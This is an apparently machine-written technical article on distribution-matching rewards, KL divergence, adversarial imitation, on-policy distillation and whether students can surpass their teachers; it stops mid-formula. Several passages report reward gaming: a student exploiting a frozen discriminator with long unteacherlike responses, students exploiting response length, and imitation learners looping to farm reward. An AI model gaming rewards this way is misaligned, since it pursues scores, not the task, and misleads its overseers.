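# Can Distribution-Matching Rewards Push a Model Beyond Its Reference Policy?

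## What is a distribution-matching reward?

A distribution-matching reward scores a model during training by how closely its behaviour resembles that of another system. Researchers use such rewards to teach simulated robots to walk from recordings of an expert, and to transfer a large language model's abilities to a smaller one. The reward does not measure success at the task. If the other system is good at the task, a model that resembles it will be good too. But a perfect copy already gets the highest possible score, so these rewards seem to cap the model at the level of the system it copies.

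### Policies, returns and targets

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a walking robot, the situation is the position and speed of its joints, and an action is a set of forces at the motors. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a policy too. The situation is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$.

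In reinforcement learning, a policy acts, a reward scores its actions, and an update makes the better-scored actions more likely. The return is the total reward from one run, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$. For a language model that gets a single score for a finished answer, the return is just that score. A policy's performance on a task is its expected return, the average over many runs. A learner trained on a matching reward may never receive the task's own reward, so we need to distinguish its matching return, which measures how well it matches the target, from its task return, which measures how well it does the task. Surpassing the target means getting a higher expected task return than the target does.

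The target policy is the policy that the reward pulls the learner toward. In imitation learning, it is the policy of a demonstrator, a person or program whose recorded behaviour the learner imitates. In distillation, it is a teacher model, and the learner is the student.

Many papers say "reference policy" instead, and they use the phrase for two different things. In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) mean the policy that the learner imitates. They wanted to improve on it because existing methods guaranteed only a result almost as good as the reference. That guarantee is useless if the reference is the set of rules that already lays out a website's landing page, since the site can keep using the rules. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "reference model" for a fixed policy, typically the learner's own starting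 checkpoint, from which a penalty measures how far the learner has drifted, and *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) uses the term the same way. The difference matters for any claim about going "beyond the reference", because almost any successful training takes a model beyond its own starting checkpoint, whereas it is puzzling that a model could go beyond the policy it is copying.

### KL divergence in two directions

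To reward resemblance, one needs a number for how far apart two policies are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ measures how much more likely outcomes drawn from $P$ are under $P$ than under $Q$, averaged on a log scale. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value also depends on which distribution the outcomes are drawn from. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{student})$, averages over outcomes from the target, while reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{target})$, averages over outcomes from the student.

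Suppose the target is a driver who passes a tree on the left half of the time and on the right the other half. With natural logarithms, four possible students come out like this:

| Student's left / right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 99% / 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 100% / 0% | infinite | 0.69 |

If the target goes left half the time and the student always goes left, forward KL is infinite, because the target sometimes goes right and the student gives that zero probability. Reverse KL is only 0.69, because the student's only move is one the target often makes. If the target instead goes left 99% of the time and the student splits evenly, forward KL is 0.64 and reverse KL is 1.61, because half of the student's draws are right turns, which the target almost never makes.

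The peaks of a distribution are its modes, here "left" and "right". Forward KL is mode-covering: the student must give some probability to everything the target does. Reverse KL is mode-seeking, as *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains, because the student pays for putting probability where the teacher puts little and not for dropping modes that the teacher covers. (The table shows a small charge for dropping one, but a bounded charge.)

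The tree example comes from *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Barnes and colleagues, 2019). The learner's steering angle had to follow a single bell curve of fixed width, so it could not reproduce two separate peaks. Minimizing forward KL puts the curve in the middle to cover both sides, and the car drives into the tree, whereas reverse KL leads the car to one side. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) fits a single bell curve to a two-peaked target and finds the same difference between forward and reverse KL.

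The two divergences favor different students in these examples because the student isn't flexible enough to copy the target exactly. If it were, an exact copy would bring both divergences to zero. When an exact copy is out of reach, neither direction is always better. Agarwal and colleagues found that mode-seeking divergences often gave higher quality but less varied output, and that the best choice depended on the task.

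### Turning the divergence into a reward

Reverse KL averages over the student's own outputs, and so does reinforcement learning, which makes the conversion short. Let the student produce an output $y$, and pay it

$$r(y) = \log \pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y \mid x).$$

The average of this reward over the student's outputs is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{target})$, so a student that raises its average reward is getting closer to the target in KL divergence. The 90/10 student from the table earns $\log(0.5/0.9) = -0.59$ for each left turn and $\log(0.5/0.1) = +1.61$ for each right turn. Its average reward is $0.9(-0.59) + 0.1(1.61) = -0.37$, which is the table's figure with the sign flipped. As training makes right turns more common, the reward for them shrinks, and at 50/50 every turn earns zero.

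A distribution-matching reward compares the student's current behavior with the target's, so no action has a fixed reward. A turn that earns a bonus early in training can earn a penalty later if the student starts producing turns like it more often than the target does.

Forward KL doesn't need this machinery because it averages over the target's outputs, so ordinary supervised learning on recorded outputs minimizes it. This is called behavioural cloning in robotics and supervised fine-tuning in language models. In both, the learner trains only on situations the target reached, so one early mistake can put it in a situation the recordings don't cover, and its errors then accumulate.

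Computing the reward above requires the target's probability of the student's output. The two main families of methods differ in how they obtain that probability.

### Discriminators

A recording of an expert shows what the expert did, but not how probable each action was. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) avoid needing those probabilities by training a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Training alternates between updating the discriminator on new examples of the learner's behaviour and using reinforcement learning to move the learner toward behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Each example pairs a situation with an action, so the learner has to reach the same situations as the expert and act the same way in them.

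The discriminator's output replaces the missing probabilities. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that the best possible discriminator's raw score for a situation-action pair equals the log of how often the expert produces that pair minus the log of how often the learner does. This is the reward from the last section, with frequencies of pairs in place of output probabilities. Using the raw score as the reward minimizes reverse KL. Ho and Ermon's version minimizes a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each policy with the average of the two.

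Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. They scored each policy on a scale where random actions get 0 and the expert gets 1, which reflects the field's goal of equalling the expert. On the harder locomotion tasks, the method almost always scored at least 0.7. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert exactly, while behavioural cloning never scored above 0.6.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether mode-seeking explains these gains by building a discriminator method that minimizes forward KL instead of reverse KL. With four demonstrations of a simulated running robot, behavioural cloning scored −62, the reverse-KL method 8,043 and the forward-KL method 7,924. In this test, nearly all of the improvement came from matching the situations that the expert visits, and the direction of the divergence made hardly any difference. They left open what would happen with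 an expert that has several distinct styles, as in the tree example.

The same method works when the teacher is a language model whose owner releases text but no probabilities. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models against a discriminator that compared their responses with those of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) proved that the ideal discriminator score is again $\log(\text{teacher}/\text{student})$, plus a constant for each prompt that cancels when training compares several responses to the same prompt. In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student gives A 20% of the time and B 80%. The ideal score is then higher for A than for B by $\log 16$, or about 2.77.

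All this holds only while the discriminator is updated along with the student. A frozen discriminator is an ordinary reward model, and a student can exploit its mistakes. When Chi and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student learned within about 300 training steps to get high scores with responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's.

### On-policy distillation

If the target is a language model whose probabilities are available, no discriminator is necessary. In on-policy distillation the student writes a response, and the teacher reads it and reports, for every token, how likely it would have been to write that token at that point. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the reward splits up the same way:

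$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The reward is positive when the teacher finds the token likelier than the student does and negative when it finds it less likely, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) spells out. Scoring only the token that the student happened to write gives a noisy estimate of the reverse KL at that point, but one that is right on average, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). Comparing the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary removes that noise and costs more.

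"On-policy" means that the student writes the text it is trained on, and the term doesn't specify the direction of the divergence. Agarwal and colleagues tried both directions, and mixtures of them, on student-written text. Most later work uses reverse KL and tends to simplify the objective by scoring each token separately, ignoring its effect on the rest of the response.

Song and Zheng point out a further limit: a negative reward makes the student less likely to write a token without showing it a better one, so it does little to directly promote alternatives that the student almost never tries. Even so, on-policy distillation has spread quickly. In a post on its mathematics, Fu, Huang and colleagues list the reports on the language models Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among those that describe it or a similar method.

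### Outcome rewards

An outcome reward pays for success, however the policy achieved it. A program checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right, and the response gets 1 or 0. As Yang and colleagues lay it out, every token before the last earns nothing, and the last one earns the score for the whole response. No other policy appears in the reward itself, and any policy that always succeeds gets the maximum. In practice developers often add a KL penalty toward an anchor, which does bring in a second policy. (Yang and colleagues use that anchor to rewrite distillation as a log-ratio reward whose weight can be turned up to aim past the teacher.)

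Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the two kinds of reward to learning chess. With an outcome reward, the player learns only who won, while with a teacher's reward, somebody grades every move. It also describes a student that is asked how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, treats the question as plain arithmetic, and gets it wrong. The teacher's reward penalizes the phrases where the reasoning went wrong, but not the final answer, which follows predictably from the text before it. An outcome reward would have penalized the whole response because of that answer.

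Grading every token helps the student learn quickly. Thinking Machines Lab cites Qwen team results in which outcome-based reinforcement learning raised a small model's score on a mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6%, using 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation raised the same starting model's score to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. Thinking Machines Lab also calls reverse KL "unhackable", since a low value always means behaviour that the teacher would be likely to produce. That holds only as far as the teacher can be trusted, because the student gets as much reward for copying a confident mistake as for copying a correct step.

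### Four meanings of "beyond"

A claim that a student has gone beyond its target can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most common basis for saying that a student has surpassed its teacher is a higher average score. In Chi and colleagues' tests on held-out chat prompts, GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave their 14-billion-parameter student 52.1 and its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, 51.7. They call the two comparable, which seems right. The student had scored 50.0 before any distillation, and on one of the other test sets it was already ahead of the teacher at that point, 50.0 to 49.9. Because the two scored so close together before distillation, a higher score on this scale is weak evidence that the student has surpassed the teacher.

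A student can also beat the target's best demonstration, which is harder than beating its average. Suppose a driver's laps take between 60 and 80 seconds and average 70. A student can beat that average by lapping in 65 seconds every time, but consistency at that pace will never beat the driver's best lap of 60 seconds.

A policy can also be judged by its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in $n$ attempts, often written pass@n. Going beyond the target in coverage means solving problems that the target never solves. *Stream of Search* runs this kind of test on a language model trained on written-out search strategies, using problems that none of those strategies had solved. Average score and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose a teacher solves each of ten problems half of the time, and its student solves eight of them every time and the other two never. The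 student averages 80% and the teacher 50%, but over many attempts the teacher solves all ten problems and the student solves only eight.

The last meaning is exceeding human ability, which depends on the target. A student that overtakes a weak teacher model may still do worse than a competent person, but a perfect copy of a modern chess engine beats every human player without being better than the engine at anything.

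## Why would matching a policy cap performance?

According to the cap argument, a learner that maximizes a matching reward can't outperform its target.

### The proof

For some prompt, let $P(y)$ be the target's probability of writing response $y$ and $Q(y)$ the student's. The student's average reward is the average of $\log(P/Q)$ over its own responses. The logarithm of a number $z$ is never more than $z - 1$, and equals it only when $z = 1$, so

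$$\sum_y Q(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} \;\le\; \sum_y Q(y)\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} - 1\right) \;\le\; 0.$$

The average reward is zero only if $P(y) = Q(y)$ for every response. The policy with the highest matching return is therefore the target.

For any task reward $R(y)$, the student's expected return is $\sum_y Q(y)R(y)$, which becomes the target's own return, $\sum_y P(y)R(y)$, once $Q = P$. The choice of task reward doesn't matter, because training used none of them. The student therefore gets the target's expected score on arithmetic, politeness, or any other measure. It also has the same coverage for any number of attempts and the same chance of producing an unusually good answer, so the proof rules out going beyond the target in those ways too.

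The other divergences used for matching are also zero only when the two policies coincide, so the choice of divergence changes how training reaches the target but not the endpoint. The proof holds regardless of the target's quality, so if the target gets everything wrong, the optimal student does too.

### Near-copies

Training rarely brings the divergence all the way to zero, so we also need to know how far a near-copy's performance can differ from the target's. Suppose every response gets a task return between 0 and 1. The total variation distance (TV) between two policies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. The gap in expected return is widest when the task pays 1 for exactly the responses that one policy favours and 0 for all the others, and the gap then equals the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information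 theory, limits that distance in turn:

$$|J(\text{student}) - J(\text{target})| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

Here $J$ is the expected task return and KL is the divergence in either direction, in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.

If the KL divergence between student and target is 0.02 nats, their success rates differ by at most $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. If the target solves half of the problems, the student solves between 40% and 60% of them. The bound is nearly tight here, because any student that solves 60% must be at least 0.0201 nats from a target that solves 50%.

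The bound limits how much better the student can do than its target as tightly as it limits how much worse. People usually read it as a reassurance that a close copy won't do much worse than the original. In the tree example, the student that turns left 90% of the time when its target turns left half the time has a reverse KL of 0.37, so the bound allows a gap of 0.43 in either direction. If left turns earn a reward of 1 and right turns earn 0, the student averages 0.9 and the target averages 0.5. If those rewards are swapped, the matching reward stays the same, but the student averages 0.1 while the target still averages 0.5.

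The same inequality applies when developers train a model on a task reward and penalize it for drifting from its starting checkpoint. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses it to explain why reward gains grow roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The inequality assumes that returns lie in a fixed range, and most reward models have no maximum score, but Mroueh proves that a square-root limit still holds if very high scores are rare enough under the starting policy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the limit with an exact formula. The best possible gain is $\beta$ times the sum of the forward and reverse KL between the old policy and the new one, where $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty.

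To gain the full 0.1, a near-copy of a target that is right half the time would have to use its 0.02 nats to make every correct response 1.2 times as likely and every wrong one 0.8 times as likely. That requires knowing which responses are correct, and the matching reward doesn't provide that information. Even training on the task reward itself tends to gain less than the limit. In tests on safety and summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that three common training algorithms fell substantially short of it, while drawing many responses and keeping the one with the highest score came close.

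The bound is loose for long responses. Ke and colleagues show that the reverse KL between whole runs equals the number of steps times the average reverse KL per step, measured in the situations the student reaches. A student that differs from its teacher by only 0.004 nats per token is 2 nats away over a 500-token response, and at 2 nats the bound allows a gap of 1, which is no limit at all. To guarantee a gap of 0.1 or less, the student would have to be within 0.00004 nats per token. So even when a student closely matches its teacher on each token, the bound allows it to perform much better or much worse.

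A student that stays close to its target can also exceed it by more in coverage, the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts, than in average performance. Suppose the target solves a hard problem on 1% of attempts and the student on 3.5%. Their policies can be less than 0.02 nats apart, but in 50 attempts the target has about a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once and the student about 83%.

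### Tasks with many steps

Because a learner can drift into situations that the expert never meets, the proof for tasks with many steps has to count situations and actions together. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each pair of situation $s$ and action $a$, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

*Imitation with Neural Density Models* (Kim, Jindal and colleagues) writes the expected return as the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all situation-action pairs, where $\rho_\pi$ is the policy's occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore get the same return under every reward that depends only on the situation and the action. The occupancy measure is the distribution that discriminator methods try to match.

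Ghasemipour and colleagues point out that behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation both recover the expert's policy exactly at the optimum. The methods differ in how much a remaining error can hurt performance, which Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) worked out in *Of Moments and Matching*. A moment is the average of some function over a policy's behaviour, such as average speed. If the learner matches the expert's average for every function in a class that contains the true reward, it gets the expert's return, even though nobody knows which function is the reward.

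The functions can be candidate rewards for single steps or candidate values. The value of an action is the total reward from taking it and then following some policy. In the table, $T$ is the number of steps, each with a reward between −1 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the average matching error per step. $H$ is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from any mistake. The last column leaves out constant factors.

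| What the learner matches | What it needs | Worst-case gap | Gap for $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, on its own runs | The environment | $\varepsilon T$ | 0.1 |
| Values, in the expert's situations | Recordings only | $\varepsilon T^2$ | 10 |
| Values, in its own situations | The environment and an expert to consult | $\varepsilon H T$ | 0.5 if $H = 5$, 10 if $H = 100$ |

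Behavioural cloning belongs in the middle row. Swamy and colleagues explain the $T^2$ with the example of a cliff. The expert never steps off it, and a learner that does stays at the bottom for the rest of the run, losing 1 point per step. The learner's average error on the expert's recordings can be tiny even if all of its errors come at the first step. With the table's numbers, such a learner has a 10% chance of falling and losing about 100 points, which is an average loss of 10 points. Matching rewards on the learner's own runs prevents this, because every step spent at the bottom then counts as a mismatch.

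On-policy distillation has the access that the bottom row requires, since the teacher can score any text the student writes. Whether it avoids compounding errors depends on how easily the teacher could recover from the student's mistakes. A mistake does little harm if the teacher would correct it a sentence later, but one that ruins the rest of the answer is like the cliff.

The approach in the top row seems to offer the best guarantee and requires less access than the one in the bottom row, but its search is much harder. Suppose there are four possible actions at each of ten steps, and every sequence of actions leads somewhere different. A learner matching rewards may have to search over $4^{10}$ runs, more than a million, while one that can choose its action separately at each step has only 40 options.

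Swamy and colleagues bound how far the learner can score below the expert. Their function classes contain the negative of every function in them, so the same argument with the signs reversed bounds how far the learner can score above the expert. Weaker matching allows a larger gap in either direction. If the expert always walks off the cliff, a clone with a 10% chance of failing to copy that first step could score about 10 points higher than the expert.

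### Matching chosen features

A learner can be subject to the cap without being a copy at all. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to teach driving without having to write down a reward for it. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane, with unknown weights $w$. The feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ are the discounted totals of each feature under a policy, averaged over runs. A policy's expected return is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, and if the weights' absolute values sum to at most 1,

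$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E)| \;\le\; \|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\|,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert. A learner that gets within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's feature totals gets within $\varepsilon$ of its return, whatever the weights are. The learner need not drive like the expert, because, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes, several different policies can have the same feature expectations.

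Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the guarantee has a drawback, since it means the apprentice will do almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly".

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and finds the weights for which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It trains the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is below $\varepsilon$. The final learner picks a policy from the collection at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature totals close to the expert's. Only the mixture's average return has to match the expert's. Unless all the policies in the mixture perform equally well, some do better than the average and may beat the expert. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer could test the policies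 by hand and choose an acceptable one, but that choice would add a judgement that isn't in the demonstrations.

The guarantee covers only rewards built from the chosen features. Suppose the features record collisions, lane and speed, but the car's owner also cares about fuel. Two drivers can have identical feature totals even if one of them brakes and accelerates constantly, so a learner that matches the expert's totals perfectly might burn much more fuel than the expert, or much less. Abbeel and Ng show that the possible shortfall grows in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features leave unexplained, so the guarantee is useful only if the list of features is nearly complete.

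*Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) argues that the guarantee also requires the features to have the same scaling in the algorithm as in the true reward. For example, if a feature gives the distance to the nearest pedestrian in kilometres, an error of 0.005 looks negligible but is five metres.

### Discriminators that reward something else

Adversarial imitation gets its reward from a discriminator, which avoids choosing features by hand, but that reward can still favor something other than matching. Let $D$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a situation-action pair came from the expert. Many implementations use $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward, which is never negative. When the learner matches the expert perfectly, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 every time, so the learner receives a reward of $-\log 0.5 \approx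 0.69$ at every step. Reinforcement learning maximizes the total reward over an episode, so if the learner has any control over when the episode ends, it can get a higher total than a perfect copy by making the episode longer.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three states. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another policy goes to the second state, returns to the first, and then follows the expert's route to the goal. An ideal discriminator gives zero reward for the step back, because the expert never takes it. It gives 0.69 for each step from the first state to the second and 1.10 for the step to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns 2.44 in total, compared with 1.78 for the expert's route.

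Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider a learner that follows the expert until just before the end of the task, then alternates forever between wrong actions, which earn nothing, and correct ones, which earn the full reward. This earns more than finishing the task whenever the discount factor is at least 0.618. At 0.99, a common setting, the loop earns about 50 times the reward for the final step that the learner gives up.

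The other common reward, $\log D$, is never positive, so every additional step lowers the learner's total reward and the learner does best to end the episode quickly. That helps if the only way to end it is to finish the task. Jena and colleagues also tested grid worlds where an episode can end without success, such as one where opening any of four doors ends the episode but only the red door counts as success. In these worlds, learners trained on the negative reward settled on poor policies.

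Kostrikov and colleagues measured how much of an imitator's success can come from the sign of its reward, using a simulated one-legged hopper whose episode ends if it gets into a bad pose. They replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5, which kept the reward positive but gave the learner no information from the expert. The learner still got about a third of the expert's return, more than behavioural cloning got from real demonstrations. On a robot-arm task where speed mattered, the same always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

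To fix this, they treat the end of an episode as a state that the learner stays in forever, and let the discriminator learn a reward for that state too. All episodes then have the same length, as the matching argument requires. Jena and colleagues object that this treats all endings the same, whether the learner opened the right door or the wrong one. They prefer the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative. This is the discriminator's raw score, which for an ideal discriminator is zero at every step once the learner matches the expert, so extra steps add no reward. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already noticed that early in training, the discriminator easily tells the learner from the expert, so most of these rewards are negative and the learner starts ending episodes early. This bias disappears once the learner matches the expert, but it can prevent the learner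 from reaching that point.

On-policy distillation has a similar weakness. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that students can improve their objective by exploiting response length, without reasoning any better, because the token-level rewards are added together. For example, a student that loses 0.1 per token loses 20 over 200 tokens but only 5 over 50, so it can gain by stopping at 50 unless the penalty for stopping where the teacher wouldn't is more than 15.

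These biases complicate any claim that a learner has surpassed its demonstrator. If the demonstrator tends to fall over and the reward favors staying upright, the learner may well stay up longer. That improvement would come from the choice of reward formula, and the learner would not be at the matching optimum. An easy way to check for this is to repeat the training with the discriminator's output fixed at 0.5.

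### Five premises

Experimental results often fit the cap argument. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found that on-policy distillation raised every student's accuracy on a single attempt but left it below the teacher's, with the smallest students furthest behind. Coverage changed little, usually by 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, because the gains came from problems the students could already solve some of the time. This is weak evidence for the cap, though, since small models would probably trail a larger one under most kinds of training. Testing the cap properly requires a student that could do better than its teacher.

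The proof also depends on five premises, and each of them can fail:

1. Training reaches the optimum. Real training is a finite series of partial updates, as *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) points out, and a student may overtake its teacher before it has finished learning to match it.

2. The student can represent the target. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) trained four models on synthetic tasks. When the task was a procedure that the student could learn, reverse KL fell toward zero and accuracy rose above 95%. When the answers depended on facts that the student lacked, the divergence levelled off above zero and accuracy never got much past 30%. There the mismatch hurt, but a strong student that fails to reproduce a weak teacher's mistakes can end up better than the teacher.

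3. There is one target, and we judge it by sampling from it as it is. The most common answer from several targets, or from many samples of one, can be better than a typical single answer.

4. The reward and the penalty carry equal weight. Kim and colleagues split the matching objective into a reward for doing what the target is likely to do and an entropy term, which in effect penalizes doing any one thing too often. The two balance exactly at the target, and extra weight on the reward moves the optimum past it.

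5. The target's behaviour is the only information the learner gets. A ranking of demonstrations from worse to better can tell the learner which way to improve. Even knowing whether more of each feature is good or bad is enough to remove the upper limit in Syed and Schapire's version of feature matching: if some policy has more of every good feature and less of every bad one than the expert, it is better under any weights, and their algorithm can move toward it without knowing what the weights are.

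## Can pooling or sharpening a target's answers beat the target?

The proof of the cap assumes that the student has a single target and that both are compared on randomly sampled answers, but neither assumption has to hold. A model trained on the games of thousands of chess players has no single player as its target, and a user can ask for its most likely move instead of a random sample. These changes can make a model perform better than everyone it learned from, even though nobody tells it which answers are right.

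### Pooling demonstrators

Suppose three chess players face the same three positions and each blunders in a different one, so each player gets two out of three right. A model that matches their pooled record gives the right move a probability of 2/3 in every position. If it samples its moves from these probabilities, it also gets two out of three right on average. If it always plays its most likely move, it gets all three right, because two of the three players chose the right move in each position.

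Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *Transcendence*. A model transcends if its expected reward is higher than that of the best demonstrator in its training data. They assume that every demonstrator is equally likely to have labelled any given input. A perfectly fitted model then reproduces the average of the demonstrators' policies, so its expected reward is the average of theirs. That average can't exceed the best demonstrator's expected reward, so plain sampling never transcends. This is the cap argument with the pool of demonstrators as the target.

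Lowering the sampling temperature changes that. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results, so $\tau = 1$ leaves the model unchanged and a temperature near 0 nearly always picks the most likely token. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always giving the most likely output beats the best demonstrator. One demonstrator can be enough. If a player knows the right move but sometimes plays a random one, the mistakes are spread over many moves and the right move remains the most common.

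To test this, they trained language models with 50 million parameters to predict the text of games from Lichess, a free chess site. Each model saw only games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text contained no ratings and no picture of the board. They then rated the models by having them play the chess engine Stockfish at three difficulty levels.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not exceed its ceiling. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that voting removes blunders. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning for the model with a ceiling of 1000 by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

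Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. In support, they found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating ceiling rose. However, this comparison covers only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. The chess results are therefore consistent with a need for diversity but don't isolate its effect. The researchers also stress that their models removed errors, and that they have no evidence of the models finding moves a human expert couldn't.

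### Shared mistakes and separate specialities

If all three players in the example make the same blunder in a position, it becomes the most likely move there and voting makes it certain. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled whether experts shared errors by inventing a world of fictional facts. Each simulated expert believed some of the facts and a false version of the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing got over 80% of its answers right at temperature 0, but did only about as well as a single expert at temperature 1. A vote can work at such low accuracy because the false beliefs were independent. For a given fact, about 20 experts agree on the truth, while the other 80 are spread over many false versions.

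Real people often share misconceptions, but a model can still benefit if people mostly write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is always right about law and always wrong about cryptography, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Each scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields. If each writes 90% of their text in their own field, a model that matches the pooled text is right 90% of the time in both, even with plain sampling. The impossibility proof doesn't apply because the lawyer and the cryptographer are no longer equally likely to have labelled each input. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, models trained on experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts could reach near-perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they kept closely to their specialities.

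Another experiment used questions that no single expert could answer, because each one required combining two facts known to different experts. A model with a billion parameters got 34% of these right, against 20% for a simple statistical shortcut, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact first. The model therefore surpassed the experts in the range of questions it could answer as well as in average score. The cap argument doesn't apply to this result, because the pool contains no answers to these questions for the model to match.

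### Sharpening a single target

On average, the matching reward is $\log P(y)$ plus the student's entropy, which rises as its responses become more varied. If training drops the entropy term, the student's best strategy changes from copying the target's distribution to always giving the target's most likely response.

Giving the entropy a weight $\tau$ covers everything in between. The policy that maximizes the average of $\log P(y)$ plus $\tau$ times the entropy is

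$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)^\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\tau}.$$

This is called the power distribution. An $\alpha$ of 1 gives an exact copy, and as $\alpha$ grows, the policy approaches the most likely response. Raising $\alpha$ is called sharpening. (It amounts to scaling up a log-ratio reward whose comparison policy, the one in the denominator, treats all responses as equally likely.)

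Whether sharpening helps depends on the target. Suppose there are three problems, each with one correct and one wrong response. The table gives the average success rate for two targets.

| Target's chance of success on each problem | Plain sampling | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 4$ | Most likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 0.9, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

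Both targets end at 0.33 because each has only one problem on which the correct response is more likely. That is an improvement for the first target and a loss of almost half for the second.

The first target gets worse before it gets better, and a formula from Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, explains why. If $p$ is the chance of success on a problem at the current $\alpha$, then

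$$\frac{dp}{d\alpha} = p(1-p)\,\delta,$$

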